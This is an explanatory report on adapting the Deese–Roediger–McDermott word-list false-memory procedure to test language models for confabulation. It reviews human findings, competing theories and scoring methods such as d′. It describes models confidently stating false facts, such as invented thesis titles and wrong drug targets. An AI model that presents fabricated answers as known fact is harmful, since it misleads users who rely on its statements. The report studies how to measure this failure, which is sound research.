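# False recall and language models: can lure tests measure confabulation?

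## False recall in people and confident false answers from language models

In the Deese–Roediger–McDermott (DRM) procedure, a memory test, people study a list of related words and then try to recall or recognise them. The list leaves out the word that links the others. For example, one list includes bed, rest, awake, tired and dream, but not "sleep". Psychologists call the missing word the critical lure, and people often report it. In *Creating False Memories*, Roediger and McDermott (1995) read six such lists to a class of students, who wrote down the lure for 40% of the lists even though they had been told not to guess. A recalled word that was not on the list is called an intrusion.

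Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce false answers that look similar to people's false recall. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, without web search. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". DeepSeek gave a title about algebraic methods in machine learning, and Llama gave one about algorithms for playing games. All three titles were plausible for a thesis in Kalai's field, but they were all wrong, and so were the years given with them.

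The student who writes "sleep" remembers what the list was about but not exactly which words were on it. Something similar may have happened in the models if training left a trace of what Kalai works on without preserving the exact title of his thesis. In that case, what psychologists know about lures might help researchers test how prone a model is to fabricate, perhaps better than current factuality tests do. But the similarity could be superficial, because a model that has learned what computer science thesis titles look like could make one up even if the real title never appeared in its training text.

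### Gist, verbatim memory and two kinds of test

Verbatim memory is memory for the exact item or wording a person studied. It includes surface details, such as how the speaker sounded saying "pillow". Retrieving it helps people accept words that were on the list and reject words that were not.

Gist is the meaning or theme of what a person studied, without its exact form. The gist of the sleep list might be "words about going to bed", which fits "sleep" at least as well as "pillow". *How gist and association affect false memory* (Chang, Brainerd and colleagues, 2025) sets out fuzzy-trace theory, in which people store gist and verbatim traces separately and the gist traces fade more slowly. In a rival theory, the error comes from learned associations between individual words.

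The type of test also matters. In a recall test, people produce the words from memory; Roediger and McDermott allowed two and a half minutes per list. In a recognition test, people see a word and judge whether it was on the list. Roediger and McDermott's first recognition test had 42 words, 30 of which the students had not heard in the lists. The hit rate is the share of studied words that people call "studied", and the false-alarm rate is the share of unstudied words that they call "studied". Some people readily say yes to any word. Testers estimate this response bias with unrelated controls, unstudied words with no link to any list.

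Models face the same two kinds of question. "What was the title of Kalai's dissertation?" calls for recall, and "Was this its title?" for recognition. Kalai and colleagues connect the two mathematically for a model fresh from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns the statistics of a large body of text. Let *V* be the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible false ones. Now use the model's own probabilities to sort statements, counting anything more probable than 1/|*E*| as valid. On a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors, this sorting goes wrong at some rate, err_sort. The rate err at which the model generates falsehoods then satisfies

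err ≥ 2 · err_sort − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

The term |*V*|/|*E*| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays, where each person has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration and tends to be small after pretraining. When both terms are small, a model whose probabilities separate true from false poorly must give false free answers at a rate of roughly twice its sorting error or more. But the bound applies to probabilities inside the model, not to a finished chatbot's replies to yes-or-no questions, so a tester cannot infer a recall score from a recognition score.

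### Where a language-model system holds information

A system built around a language model can hold information in its weights, in the prompt or in an external memory store. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a model's trained knowledge is what it can state from them alone, without documents or tools. The prompt is the text the model is given when it answers, including instructions, the conversation so far and any document the user has pasted in. The context window limits its length. An external store is a database that the system searches for relevant entries. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey that compares these systems with the brain, makes the same division but calls the three parametric, working and explicit external memory.

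The prompt and the store overlap in practice, because the system has to copy what it retrieves into the prompt before the model can use it. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this the "dual identity" problem. The form in which the store keeps an entry matters to a tester. The store may keep the original text, but some systems first summarise conversations into facts or episodes, as Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Learning to Remember*. Unless those systems also save the original, the wording is lost before anyone asks a question.

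When the sleep list is in a model's prompt, every word remains available while the model composes its answer. The students could not look back at the list, and in the second experiment they turned over their answer sheets so that they could not see the words they had written. A model that reports "sleep" from a list in its prompt is more like a person who misreads a page on the desk than one who has forgotten it. Such errors are still possible because how well a model uses a passage depends on where the passage is in the prompt and how long the prompt is.

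The exact words of a training text usually do not survive in a model's weights. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They gave a model 50 tokens of a book (a token is a word or part of a word) and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50, then repeated this every ten characters through the book. They counted a passage as memorised if that probability reached 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% for each of the 50 tokens. By this measure, most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. There were striking exceptions, such as Llama 3.1 70B, which can reproduce nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from the book's first few words.

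Results for a multilingual model in *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) are consistent with this. Given the first half of each of 965 documents from the last part of its training data, the model on average continued in words unlike the original. One document with unusually high overlap, an Estonian medical text, had appeared in the training data several times, which suggests that repetition helps a model reproduce the original wording.

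Both tests concern running text, which limits what they can show about facts. A model may retain none of the sentences that mentioned a dissertation and still produce its title exactly. For trained knowledge, the useful counterpart of verbatim memory is probably the exact detail, such as the title, date or dose, rather than the sentence that contained it. Neither test settles the empirical question of whether models lose such details while keeping the general meaning.

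### Hallucination and confabulation

False answers from language models are usually called "hallucinations". Kalai and colleagues use the word for plausible falsehoods and follow a common division into two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the prompt. In their example, one model was asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK and answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. An extrinsic hallucination contradicts the training data or the outside world, as the dissertation titles did. This division roughly matches the one between information in the prompt and knowledge from training.

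Other researchers use "hallucination" differently, and some would drop the word. OATML, a machine-learning group at Oxford, complains in its post *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) that the term has grown to cover almost every kind of error. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that 40% used it to mean any factual error, 35% a confident factual error and 21% a departure from a given document. Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024), in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, object to the metaphor because human hallucinations are perceptions without a stimulus, and a language model perceives nothing. They prefer terms from the psychology of memory and judgement, such as "confabulation".

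In medicine, confabulation means producing false memories with no intention to deceive. *Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, who had memory impairments after frontal brain damage. He had been married for 30 years, but when someone asked him how long, he answered "4 months". When the questioner asked how he could have four children after so short a marriage, he said they were adopted, though they were his natural children. He gave both answers sincerely.

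Doctors distinguish provoked confabulation, which answers a direct question as Henry's did, from spontaneous confabulation. A chatbot's false answers are more like the provoked kind. Confabulation is also directly linked to lure tests. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* adopts a classification with four types of confabulation, ranging from intrusions in memory tests, which look the mildest, to false beliefs that patients act on. But the link is loose, because healthy students recall lures too and clinicians mostly use "confabulation" only for patients.

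Machine-learning researchers use "confabulation" in two conflicting senses. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) apply it to claims that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that fixes the chance element in a model's output. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect KRAS G12D. Farquhar and colleagues exclude errors that a model makes consistently because its training data contained them. Their detection method cannot catch these errors because it looks for variation in meaning between repeated answers. Farquhar acknowledged this limit when the University of Oxford (2024) announced the work, and added that the most dangerous failures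 are the confident and systematic ones.

Those are close to what Kim and colleagues call confabulation. (Yarin Gal is an author of both papers.) When a model answers a question wrongly, they ask it again with different wording, instructions and randomness settings. If any attempt produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". The name comes from the mistake people make when they answer "two" to the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that it was Noah's. If every attempt fails, the error is a confabulation, unless at least one response expresses doubt. They label those cases "expressed uncertainty" and do not count them as hallucinations. The labels depend on how many variations the tester tries, since one more rewording can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse.

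Both usages remain current. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, from April 2026, still uses confabulation to mean arbitrary and mutually inconsistent answers. From here on, this report uses the word more broadly than either, to mean a false answer stated confidently as if it were known. The same answer can therefore count as confabulation under one meaning but not another.

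| Behaviour when the question is repeated | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Broad meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong at first, right with another random seed | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Confabulation |
| A different wrong answer each time, with no doubt | Confabulation | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| The same wrong answer each time, with no doubt | A separate kind of error | Confabulation | Confabulation |
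| Always wrong, with doubt under some wordings | Confabulation if the answers vary | Expressed uncertainty | Confabulation only where the answer shows no doubt |

The broad meaning suits lure tests because nobody can predict whether a lure will produce the same wrong answer each time or different ones. When one word fits the gist best, as "sleep" does, the error may be the same every time. When dozens of answers fit, as with the title of a machine-learning thesis, the errors may vary. But the broad meaning also puts errors with different remedies under one name, so anyone who runs a lure test should record whether the wrong answers vary. It also leaves out whether the speaker is sincere. A clinician can judge whether Henry believes what he says, but with a model we have only the wording of the answer.

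### Two questions to keep apart

Whether language models err as people do depends on the mechanism behind the errors. A shared pattern of errors would suggest a shared mechanism, but stronger evidence would come from experiments that remove exact detail, keep the meaning intact, and check whether lure errors rise while other errors do not. Using the same terms for people and models is not evidence of a shared mechanism. Han and colleagues borrow terms such as "episodic memory" from psychology and warn that the terms do not make a model's memory equivalent to a person's.

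A lure test could be a useful measure even if the mechanisms behind false recall in people and false answers from models have nothing in common. Suppose models accept false titles only because the wording resembles common phrases in their training data. The test would still be worth running if the models that accept the most false titles also invent the most references for their users. Conversely, models might reproduce the human pattern in fine detail but all to the same degree, in which case the score would not help anyone choose between them.

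In *Development and Validation of a Paradigm for Eliciting Confabulation*, Šardi and Repovš (2025) plan a test, inspired by the DRM procedure, that would use misleading cues to probe people's long-term memory, with parallel tasks for language models. They expect models to confabulate more when prompts are vague. Even if they are right, anyone choosing a factuality test would still need to know whether a model's score on the planned test predicts what it makes up in ordinary use.

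## What the word-list experiments found and how fuzzy-trace theory explains it

In 1959 the psychologist James Deese tried to predict which wrong words people would write down when they recalled a list. He made 36 lists, each containing the 12 words that people most often give in response to another word, which he left out. The list for "needle" was thread, pin, eye, sewing, sharp, point, pricked, thimble, haystack, pain, hurt and injection. Fifty people studied the lists and recalled them straight away. The missing word turned up between 0% and 44% of the time, depending on the list, according to Revelle's 2016 lecture *A study in False Memories*.

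Deese also worked out why the lists differed. He asked a separate group of people what each list word brought to mind. The more often a list's words brought the missing word to mind, the more often the first group had falsely recalled it, with a correlation of .87 across the lists. Roediger and McDermott counted only 14 citations of Deese's paper since 1969, and some of those seemed to be mistakes. They revived his lists because they wanted to study false memory itself.

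### Roediger and McDermott's two experiments

The 36 students in the first experiment were taking a course on human memory at Rice University. Roediger read them six of the lists that had produced the most intrusions in Deese's experiment, so the 40% rate of false recall applies to strong lists, not typical ones. The students recalled 65% of the words they had heard. They recalled the critical lure about as often as words from the middle of a list, the words people remember worst.

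The students wrote down words they had not heard, other than the lure, on only 14% of the lists, so they were not guessing wildly. The lure tended to come late in a student's answer. Of all the lures the students wrote, 2% fell in the first fifth of the answer and 63% in the last fifth.

After a break of two or three minutes, the students rated words on a four-point scale from "sure it was new" to "sure it was old". The test included lures, unrelated controls and weakly related words, which for the "chair" list were "couch" and "floor".

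| Type of word | Called studied | Sure it was studied | Sure it was not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studied words | 86% | 75% | 5% |
| Critical lures | 84% | 58% | 8% |
| Weakly related words | 21% | Near 0% | 44% |
| Unrelated controls | 2% | Near 0% | 80% |

The students accepted lures almost as often as words they had really heard, though they were less often sure about the lures. They accepted weakly related words less often than lures but more often than unrelated words, so false recognition rose with how closely a word was related to the list. Earlier experiments had tested words related to just one studied word and found much smaller effects. In one that Roediger and McDermott cite, people falsely recognised 20% of synonyms and 17% of unrelated words.

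In the first experiment, the students recalled every list before the recognition test. This was a weakness because a student who had just written "sleep" might have recognised it from the answer booklet. For the second experiment, Roediger and McDermott prepared 24 lists of 15 words and played each student 16 of them. The students recalled only some of these lists before the recognition test. This time they falsely recalled 55% of the lures.

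On the recognition test, participants called lures "studied" about as often as they did the real list words. For the lists they had already recalled, the false recognition rate was 81%, compared with a false recall rate of 55%. Abadie and Rousselle (2023) repeat the 81% figure in *Short-Term Phantom Recollection in 8–10-Year-Olds and Young Adults*.

Roediger and McDermott also examined what false recognition feels like. Whenever students called a word "studied", they had to say whether they remembered it or just knew it. Remembering a word meant reliving the moment of hearing it, perhaps by recalling the words around it or what it had made them think of, while knowing it meant being confident without any such experience. The students said they remembered 58% of the lures, about the same share as for the words they had heard. Recalling a list beforehand made them more likely to say they remembered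 both the lures and the words they had heard.

Later researchers found that the size of the effect depends heavily on the materials. In *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 lists that were all built to produce false memories, and false recognition of the lure ranged from 27% to 84%. In published norms for 55 lists, false recall ranged from 1% to 65%. When 21 of Revelle's students at Northwestern University took a version of the test, they recognised 74% of the studied words and 48% of the lures, a lure rate well below the one at Rice. Because there is no single human rate to compare a language model with, a fair comparison needs people and models to take the same lists under the same conditions. It is also uncertain whether people who recall many lures are especially prone to other memory errors, such as accepting false suggestions.

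### How fuzzy-trace theory explains the lure

Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd developed fuzzy-trace theory, which separates verbatim traces from gist traces. People form both in parallel while they listen, rather than working out the gist later from what they remember of the exact words.

The verbatim traces then fade faster than gist traces, and new material interferes with them more. The person's answer at the test depends on which traces survive and which of those the test word brings back. If only the gist is left, the person correctly accepts "rest", which was on the list, but also accepts "sleep", which was not, because both words fit the theme. Gist therefore supports both true and false memory, so someone who has forgotten every exact word can still have a good hit rate, and only the false alarms reveal the loss.

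Verbatim memory helps people reject the lure. In recollection rejection, people turn down "sleep" because it reminds them of a word they heard, such as "tired". *The Trajectory of Targets and Critical Lures in the Deese/Roediger–McDermott Paradigm* (Coburn, Dogra and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which people thought aloud during a recognition test, either straight after hearing the lists or 48 hours later. Recollection rejection was the most common way of rejecting lures. For other unstudied words, people relied more on distinctiveness. Someone who hates needles, for instance, might reason that they would have remembered hearing "needle". People used both strategies less after the delay, as one would expect if exact memories had faded.

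Remembering "tired" does not prove that "sleep" was absent, because both words could have been on the list. Remembering one answer is a much safer reason to reject another when only one can be right. For example, a person who remembers the real title of a thesis can reject every other title.

Better evidence for the role of verbatim memory comes from experiments that deliberately weaken it. Abadie and Rousselle describe earlier work in which people held short lists in mind for a few seconds. They falsely recognised 11.5% of related words when they could silently repeat the list, and 31% when another task prevented this. The estimated probability that a related word would bring back the studied words fell from 39% to zero, while people still retrieved the gist 78% of the time. This is close to an ideal test of the theory because preventing repetition removed the exact detail without removing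 the meaning.

But Abadie and Rousselle did not get the same result in their own experiment, with 38 children aged 8 to 10 and 34 young adults. The participants studied eight-word lists and then did one of two tasks for a few seconds. In the harder task, they said aloud whether digits were odd or even, which was meant to stop them from repeating the words. In the easier one, they only pressed a key whenever a digit appeared. False recognition did not differ reliably between the two tasks, possibly because the experimenters announced each list's theme before reading it. This may have made the gist strong enough to produce errors after either task.

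Gist usually feels vague. A person might know that the list had something to do with music but not which words were on it. But strong gist can produce what fuzzy-trace theorists call phantom recollection, in which people seem to relive hearing a word that nobody said. They may even report that "music" was the second word on the list. Phantom recollection typically happens when people have studied many items that share a meaning and the test word is an excellent cue for that meaning. Lists built around a critical lure meet both conditions.

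Researchers measure phantom recollection by giving three groups different instructions for the same recognition test. One group accepts only studied words, another accepts only unstudied words that fit the meaning, and the third accepts both. Researchers then use equations to estimate exact memory, vague gist, phantom recollection and guessing separately from the differences between the groups. In one such experiment, phantom recollection accounted for 75% of false recognition of lures and vague gist for 24%. Phantom recollection was still the main source a week later. In Abadie and Rousselle's experiment, it accounted for half of the young adults' false memories but only 16% of the children's.

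This helps explain why the Rice students said they "remembered" so many lures. It also makes the theory harder to refute, since a false memory can be attributed to gist whether it feels vague or vivid. But the theory does make a testable prediction about when vivid false memories should occur. Abadie and Rousselle cite a study that found phantom recollection after people had studied eight related words but not after one.

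### The rival account: activation and a source check

Roediger and McDermott helped develop a different explanation, the activation-monitoring framework. It treats each word a person knows as a node in a network, with links that reflect how readily one word brings another to mind. When someone hears "bed", its node becomes active and some of the activation spreads to "sleep". "Rest", "tired" and "dream" each add more. By the end of the list, "sleep" may be as active as the words the person heard, and the person may even have thought of it while listening.

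At the test, the person has to work out why "sleep" seems familiar, a step called source monitoring. People look for details that would show they had heard the word, such as the sound of the speaker's voice, and discard words that lack them. A false memory occurs when this check fails. It can easily fail for someone who thought of "sleep" while hearing the list, because they really do remember the word and only have to mistake its source.

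Fuzzy-trace theory attributes the error to a meaning that emerges from the list as a whole, while the activation account attributes it to separate links between each list word and the lure. Both also include something that can stop the error, which is verbatim memory in fuzzy-trace theory and the source check in the activation account. This makes it difficult to tell the two accounts apart by counting how many lures people accept.

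### Separating gist from association

The measure that Deese found so predictive is now called backward associative strength. It is "backward" because Deese had started from the lure to find the list words, and this measure runs from the list words back to the lure. For a list of *n* words,

mean backward associative strength = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that people give the lure as their first response to word *i*. If the value is .14, then on average 14% of people respond to a list word with the lure.

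The words that make people think of "sleep" are mostly words about sleeping, so a list with strong associations tends to have a strong gist too. High values that seem to support the activation account could therefore also reflect gist. For a long time researchers had norms for association but nothing comparable for gist, which gave association an unfair advantage in any statistical comparison.

Chang and colleagues, including Brainerd, tried to fix this. They asked 150 students to rate how strongly the 15 words on each of 55 lists were related in meaning, on a scale from 1 to 7. These gist ratings were highly consistent. They correlated moderately (*r* = .53) with a computer measure based on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words of similar meaning close together. They also correlated with backward association (*r* = .49), but some lists with similar association have very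 different gist ratings. The "army" list (navy, soldier, rifle and so on) has a gist rating of 6.53 and an association of .14. The "black" list, which includes white, cat, funeral and coal, has almost the same association, .13, but a gist rating of only 3.39.

Chang and colleagues also collected new recognition data, because the older norms came from people who had recalled each list first. They had 530 students listen to 19 lists each, in batches of six or seven, and do arithmetic for two minutes before each recognition test. On average, the students recognised 66% of the studied words and 60% of the lures, compared with 80% and 59% in the older norms. Recalling a list first apparently raised recognition of the studied words but not of the lures, which differs from what Roediger and McDermott found.

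The researchers then tested how well gist and association predicted which lists would produce the most errors. The last two columns of the table show how much of the variation explained by their statistical model was due to one predictor alone. The model also included other features of the lists, such as how common the lure is as a word.

| Error predicted | Correlation with gist | Correlation with association | Explained by gist alone | Explained by association alone |
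|---|---|---|---|---|
| False recognition, no recall first | .50 | .53 | 10.9% | 4.6% |
| False recognition after recall | .32 | .43 | 8.5% | 2.5% |
| Immediate false recall | .37 | .73 | 0.6% | 26.7% |

Chang and colleagues conclude that gist is the stronger predictor of false recognition and association the stronger predictor of immediate false recall. The evidence is much clearer for recall, because the simple correlations for recognition are about equal and gist is the stronger predictor only after the statistical adjustments. Association also mattered less for lists with a stronger gist. Its effect on false recognition was large for the lists with the weakest gist and near zero for those with the strongest.

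Timing may partly explain why recall and recognition differ. In the recall norms, people wrote down the words right after each list, when activation from the list words should still have been high. Response-time studies suggest that this activation lasts only about 35 seconds. When Brainerd's group had people study eight short lists before recalling any of them, gist affected ordinary free recall and association did not. Chang and colleagues offer another possible reason. Association norms might predict false recall partly because they are collected by asking people to say the first word that comes to mind, which is a lot like free recall.

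The choice of test is therefore likely to affect which process dominates in an adapted version of the procedure. Performance probably depends more on links between words in an immediate recall test, and more on overall meaning in a recognition test given after some other activity.

### What happens over time

If verbatim traces fade faster than gist, people should forget studied words faster than they lose false memories of the lure. Coburn and colleagues reviewed 40 articles that tested memory for the same lists after at least two delays.

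The recall experiments mostly fit the prediction. In one, people recalled five lists immediately, after one week or after three weeks. The longer the delay, the fewer studied words they recalled, but the rate for lures stayed about the same. In another, with delays of up to seven days, recall of both studied words and lures fell, with studied words falling more steeply at first. After delays of one day to two months, people generally recalled a larger share of the lures than of the studied words. The pattern also held for pop music. People heard songs by well-known artists with each artist's biggest hit left out. Five minutes later they falsely recalled 5% of the missing hits. A week later they recalled more of those hits and fewer of the songs they had heard.

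One experiment found that false recall of lures dropped between two weeks and two months, but recall of studied words did not. At two months, participants still recalled lures more often than studied words.

Recognition results were less consistent. In one experiment with 16 lists and a 384-word test, people recognised fewer studied words after 24 hours but as many lures. In another study, with six lists and a 48-word test, recognition of studied words and lures fell at similar rates over 48 hours once the researchers corrected for response bias. Without the correction, false recognition of lures seemed to outlast recognition of studied words in one of the study's two experiments.

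Coburn and colleagues consider whether response bias could explain the persistence of lures, since people might become more willing to say "yes" as their memories fade. They think this is unlikely, because that should also have kept up the rate of "yes" responses to studied words. But many of the studies did not report how responses to unrelated words changed with delay, so the question is not fully settled.

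The activation account can also explain why lures last in memory. Each list word activates the lure, so the lure might end up with a stronger trace than any single word people heard. Coburn and colleagues therefore regard most of the long-delay findings as consistent with both theories. Fuzzy-trace theory still has an advantage, because it predicts different rates of forgetting without the extra assumption that the activation account needs about how strong the lure becomes.

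Results from very short delays seem to support the activation explanation. People falsely recognise lures within three or four seconds of seeing a four-word list, and Coburn and colleagues argue that verbatim traces should still be available then to block the error. But the rehearsal experiments that Abadie and Rousselle describe weaken this argument, because people who could not rehearse the words showed no sign of verbatim retrieval after only a few seconds. Verbatim memory seems to depend on what people do during the delay as well as on how long it lasts.

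One finding counts against the gist account. After a week, people recalled more lures from lists whose words had few associations with one another than from lists whose words had many, although more associations should mean a stronger gist and more false recall. But the number of associations may be a poor measure of gist. In Chang and colleagues' data, it correlated only moderately with the gist ratings (.50) and, unlike those ratings, did not reliably correlate with false recognition.

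### A large experiment on sleep

Researchers can also compare the accounts by testing people after sleep, which may affect memory for exact words and memory for meaning differently. The activation account suggests that people should produce more lures after sleeping, since some evidence indicates that activation spreads more easily during sleep. Fuzzy-trace theory makes no definite prediction, because sleep might strengthen verbatim traces, gist traces or both, and each would affect lures differently.

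About ten earlier studies, many with small samples, had given conflicting answers. In *A registered report testing the effect of sleep on Deese-Roediger-McDermott false memory*, Mak, O'Hagan and colleagues (2023) recruited a much larger group and fixed their methods and main analyses in advance. Their 488 participants, aged 18 to 25, studied 20 lists of eight words online. One group studied in the evening and recalled the words the next morning, about 12 hours later. Another studied in the morning and recalled the words that evening, without sleeping in between. Two more groups recalled the words immediately, one in the morning and one in the evening, to test whether time of day alone mattered.

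Among people who recalled the words immediately, those tested in the evening wrote down an average of 5.6 words that were neither studied nor lures, compared with 4.7 for those tested in the morning. The gap was wider after the 12-hour delay, when people who had stayed awake averaged 10.1 of these other intrusions and people who had slept averaged 6.8. The sleepers also recalled more of the studied words, but they produced more lures once the researchers adjusted for the number of other intrusions.

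The sleepers had better memory for the list words but also more false memories of the lures, so better exact memory does not always come with fewer false memories. Fuzzy-trace theory can explain this if sleep helps both verbatim and gist traces. The activation account predicted the increase in false memories but was less specific about the studied words. Mak and colleagues suggest that sleep may strengthen gist or spread activation while also helping people suppress or check their errors, so the experiment does not show which theory is right. The increase in false memories also calls for some caution because it appeared after a statistical adjustment.

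For a test builder, the more useful result is that lure errors and other intrusions changed in opposite directions. Someone who had added them together could easily have concluded that sleep makes false recall rarer, so test builders need to count lure errors separately.

### Four predictions for any system

The gist account leads to four predictions about any system, human or not, that can keep the meaning of what it was given while losing some of the exact detail. The activation account leads to most of the same predictions, sometimes for different reasons.

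1. Lures should attract more errors than unrelated items. The activation account makes the same prediction, because list words activate the lure and do little for unrelated words. This is the least a system must show before it makes sense to talk about gist, but it says little about the mechanism.

2. Lure errors should rise as exact memory weakens, provided that the gist survives. The activation account predicts this only in part. Losing detail makes the source check less reliable, but activation also fades, so the number of errors need not go up. In people, false recall of lures often stays level while correct recall falls. A tester should therefore look at lures relative to correct answers as well as at the number of lures.

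3. Lure errors should rise with the number of related items studied. Both accounts predict this, since extra items can strengthen the gist and also send more activation to the lure. Mak and colleagues note that false recall is lower with eight-word lists than with longer ones, and close to zero with lists of about three words. The accounts differ over which extra items should matter most. For the gist account they are items that fit the theme, and for the activation account they are items that bring the lure itself to mind.

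4. Retrieving exact detail should suppress lure errors. Here, too, the activation account agrees, because details of the original experience are what the source check uses. But the details can play different roles. In recollection rejection, remembering "tired" helps a person to reject "sleep". In a source check, what counts against "sleep" is that the person has no memory of hearing it.

A system could therefore pass all four tests without showing whether its errors come from gist or from association. To separate the two, a tester would have to vary one while holding the other steady. The "army" and "black" lists do this for people, since their words bring the lure to mind about equally often, but the "army" words share a theme much more strongly. "Army" should therefore be falsely recognized more often than "black" if gist drives the errors, and about as often if only the links between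 words matter.

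## Scoring a lure test so that gist is separated from guessing

A language model that answers "yes, studied" to every word will accept every critical lure. Its lure rate of 100% would look like extreme false memory even if it had not read the list. Some people also tend to answer "old" too often. Huff, Bodner and Gretz (2020), in *Reducing False Recognition in the Deese-Roediger/McDermott Paradigm*, excluded five participants from one experiment because they answered "old" unusually often to all types of words.

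A recognition test therefore needs unrelated controls as well as studied items and lures. The simplest score is the lure-minus-control index:

index = share of lures accepted − share of unrelated controls accepted.

A model that always says yes scores zero because it accepts lures and controls equally often. *Feelings of Contrast at Test Reduce False Memory in the Deese/Roediger-McDermott Paradigm* reports an experiment in which people accepted 63% of studied words, 37% of lures and 10% of controls, so the index (lures minus controls) was 27 percentage points.

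Subtracting the control rate from the lure rate can change the conclusion. *False memory in a second language* describes Spanish speakers who studied lists in either Spanish or English. On English lists with weak associations, they accepted 17% of the lures and 14% of the controls, a difference of only 3 percentage points, though the 17% alone might suggest a modest false-memory effect. On the weak Spanish lists, the rates were 35% and 12%, a difference of 23 points.

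The acceptance rate for controls also matters when a tester compares two conditions. Huff and colleagues had some people read the list words and others work them out from anagrams. The anagram group accepted fewer lures (48% against 62%), but it also accepted fewer controls (13% against 18%). So about 5 points of the 14-point difference in lures probably reflect greater caution about all words rather than a weaker effect of gist.

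### Choosing the controls

The best control for a lure is the lure from an unstudied list. Critical lures tend to be more common and more concrete than the other words on their lists, and people accept them more readily even when they have studied nothing related. Huff and colleagues put the usual gap at 5 to 7 percentage points, but it varies. The Spanish speakers working in Spanish accepted 15% of unstudied lures and 5% of ordinary words from the same lists, whereas the *Feelings of Contrast* experiment found almost no difference. Using the ordinary words as controls would have raised the index for the Spanish data from 30 points to 40.

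Testers can match lures and controls exactly by rotating the lists. In *False memory in a second language*, every list was studied in some versions of the test and left unstudied in others. This is easy to do with a language model. The tester gives it half the lists, tests it on the lures from all of them, then starts a fresh conversation and swaps the halves. "Sleep" is then a lure in one run and a control in the other.

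### Sensitivity: computing d′ twice

The index has a weakness of its own, which is that it depends on how willing the system is to say yes. Signal-detection theory deals with this by supposing that each test item produces some amount of evidence that it was studied, and that the system says yes when the evidence passes a threshold. A more willing system has a lower threshold. The measure d′ ("d prime") estimates how far apart two types of item lie on the evidence scale, wherever the threshold is:

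d′ = *z*(acceptance rate for one type) − *z*(acceptance rate for the other),

where *z* converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A proportion of 0.50 becomes 0, and 0.95 becomes 1.645.

Take an invented model that accepts 0.95 of studied items, 0.30 of lures and 0.05 of controls.

| Comparison | Calculation | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Studied items and lures | 1.645 − (−0.524) | 2.17 |
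| Lures and controls | −0.524 − (−1.645) | 1.12 |

The 2.17 measures how well the model distinguishes lures from items it studied. The 1.12 measures how much more a lure seems like a studied item than an unrelated item does, so it is the one to use as the score for the lure effect.

A change in the prompt could make the model more willing to say yes without changing what it retains. If the yes rate for controls rises from 0.05 to 0.30 and d′ stays at 1.12, the yes rate for lures rises to about 0.72. The index then goes from 25 points to 42, though the lures are no closer to the studied items than before. d′ is therefore the safer measure for comparing models that differ in their general willingness to say yes.

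It assumes that evidence follows a normal curve and varies by the same amount for every type of item. This assumption can fail for language models. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, found a much wider spread for false items than for studied ones, and added an index that allows for unequal spread. Another option is *A*′, a sensitivity measure that does not assume normal curves. *False Memory ≠ False Memory* computes *A*′ once for studied words against lures and once for studied words against new words, then takes the difference.

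### When a rate is 0 or 1

Language models often accept every studied item or reject every control, which makes d′ impossible to compute because *z* is infinite at 0 and 1. A common correction replaces a rate of 0 with 1/(2*N*) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of items behind that rate. With 24 controls and no false alarms, the corrected rate is 1/48, or about 0.02. The log-linear correction, which Cao and colleagues used, adds 0.5 to the number of "yes" answers and 1 to the number of items. Researchers usually apply it to every rate, extreme or not, so that all conditions are treated the same.

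Either correction makes the score depend on the length of the test. Under the 1/(2*N*) rule, a model that accepts all 12 studied items and rejects all 12 lures gets a d′ of 3.46. With 24 of each, the same perfect performance gets 4.07. Testers should therefore publish the raw counts, and should not rank two near-perfect models by d′ unless both took a test of the same length.

### Conjoint recognition: the same items under different rules

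A low lure score can mean that the system kept little of the gist, or that it kept the gist and also enough exact detail to reject the lure. Neither the index nor d′ distinguishes these cases. In *Conjoint Recognition*, Brainerd, Reyna and Mojardin (1999) proposed a test that can, at least in principle. It uses three sets of instructions, and researchers also use it to measure phantom recollection.

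The right answer to a lure is no under the studied-only rule and yes under the studied-or-related rule. Someone who sees "sleep" and remembers that the word on the list was "tired" should therefore switch answers when the rule changes, while someone who only senses that "sleep" fits should say yes both times.

Three probabilities describe what happens when a lure appears. *R* is the probability of recollection rejection. *S* is the probability that the lure seems familiar because it fits the gist, given that recollection rejection has failed. If both fail, the system guesses yes with probability *b*. Liu and Brainerd (2026), in *Evaluating the validity of the simplified conjoint-recognition model*, give the equations in full. Without the term for phantom recollection, they are:

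lures accepted, studied-only rule = (1 − *R*)*S* + (1 − *R*)(1 − *S*)*b*₁

lures accepted, studied-or-related rule = *R* + (1 − *R*)*S* + (1 − *R*)(1 − *S*)*b*₂

Controls have no studied counterpart and no shared gist, so the equations treat every "yes" to a control as a guess. The rates of "yes" to controls under the two rules therefore estimate *b*₁ and *b*₂.

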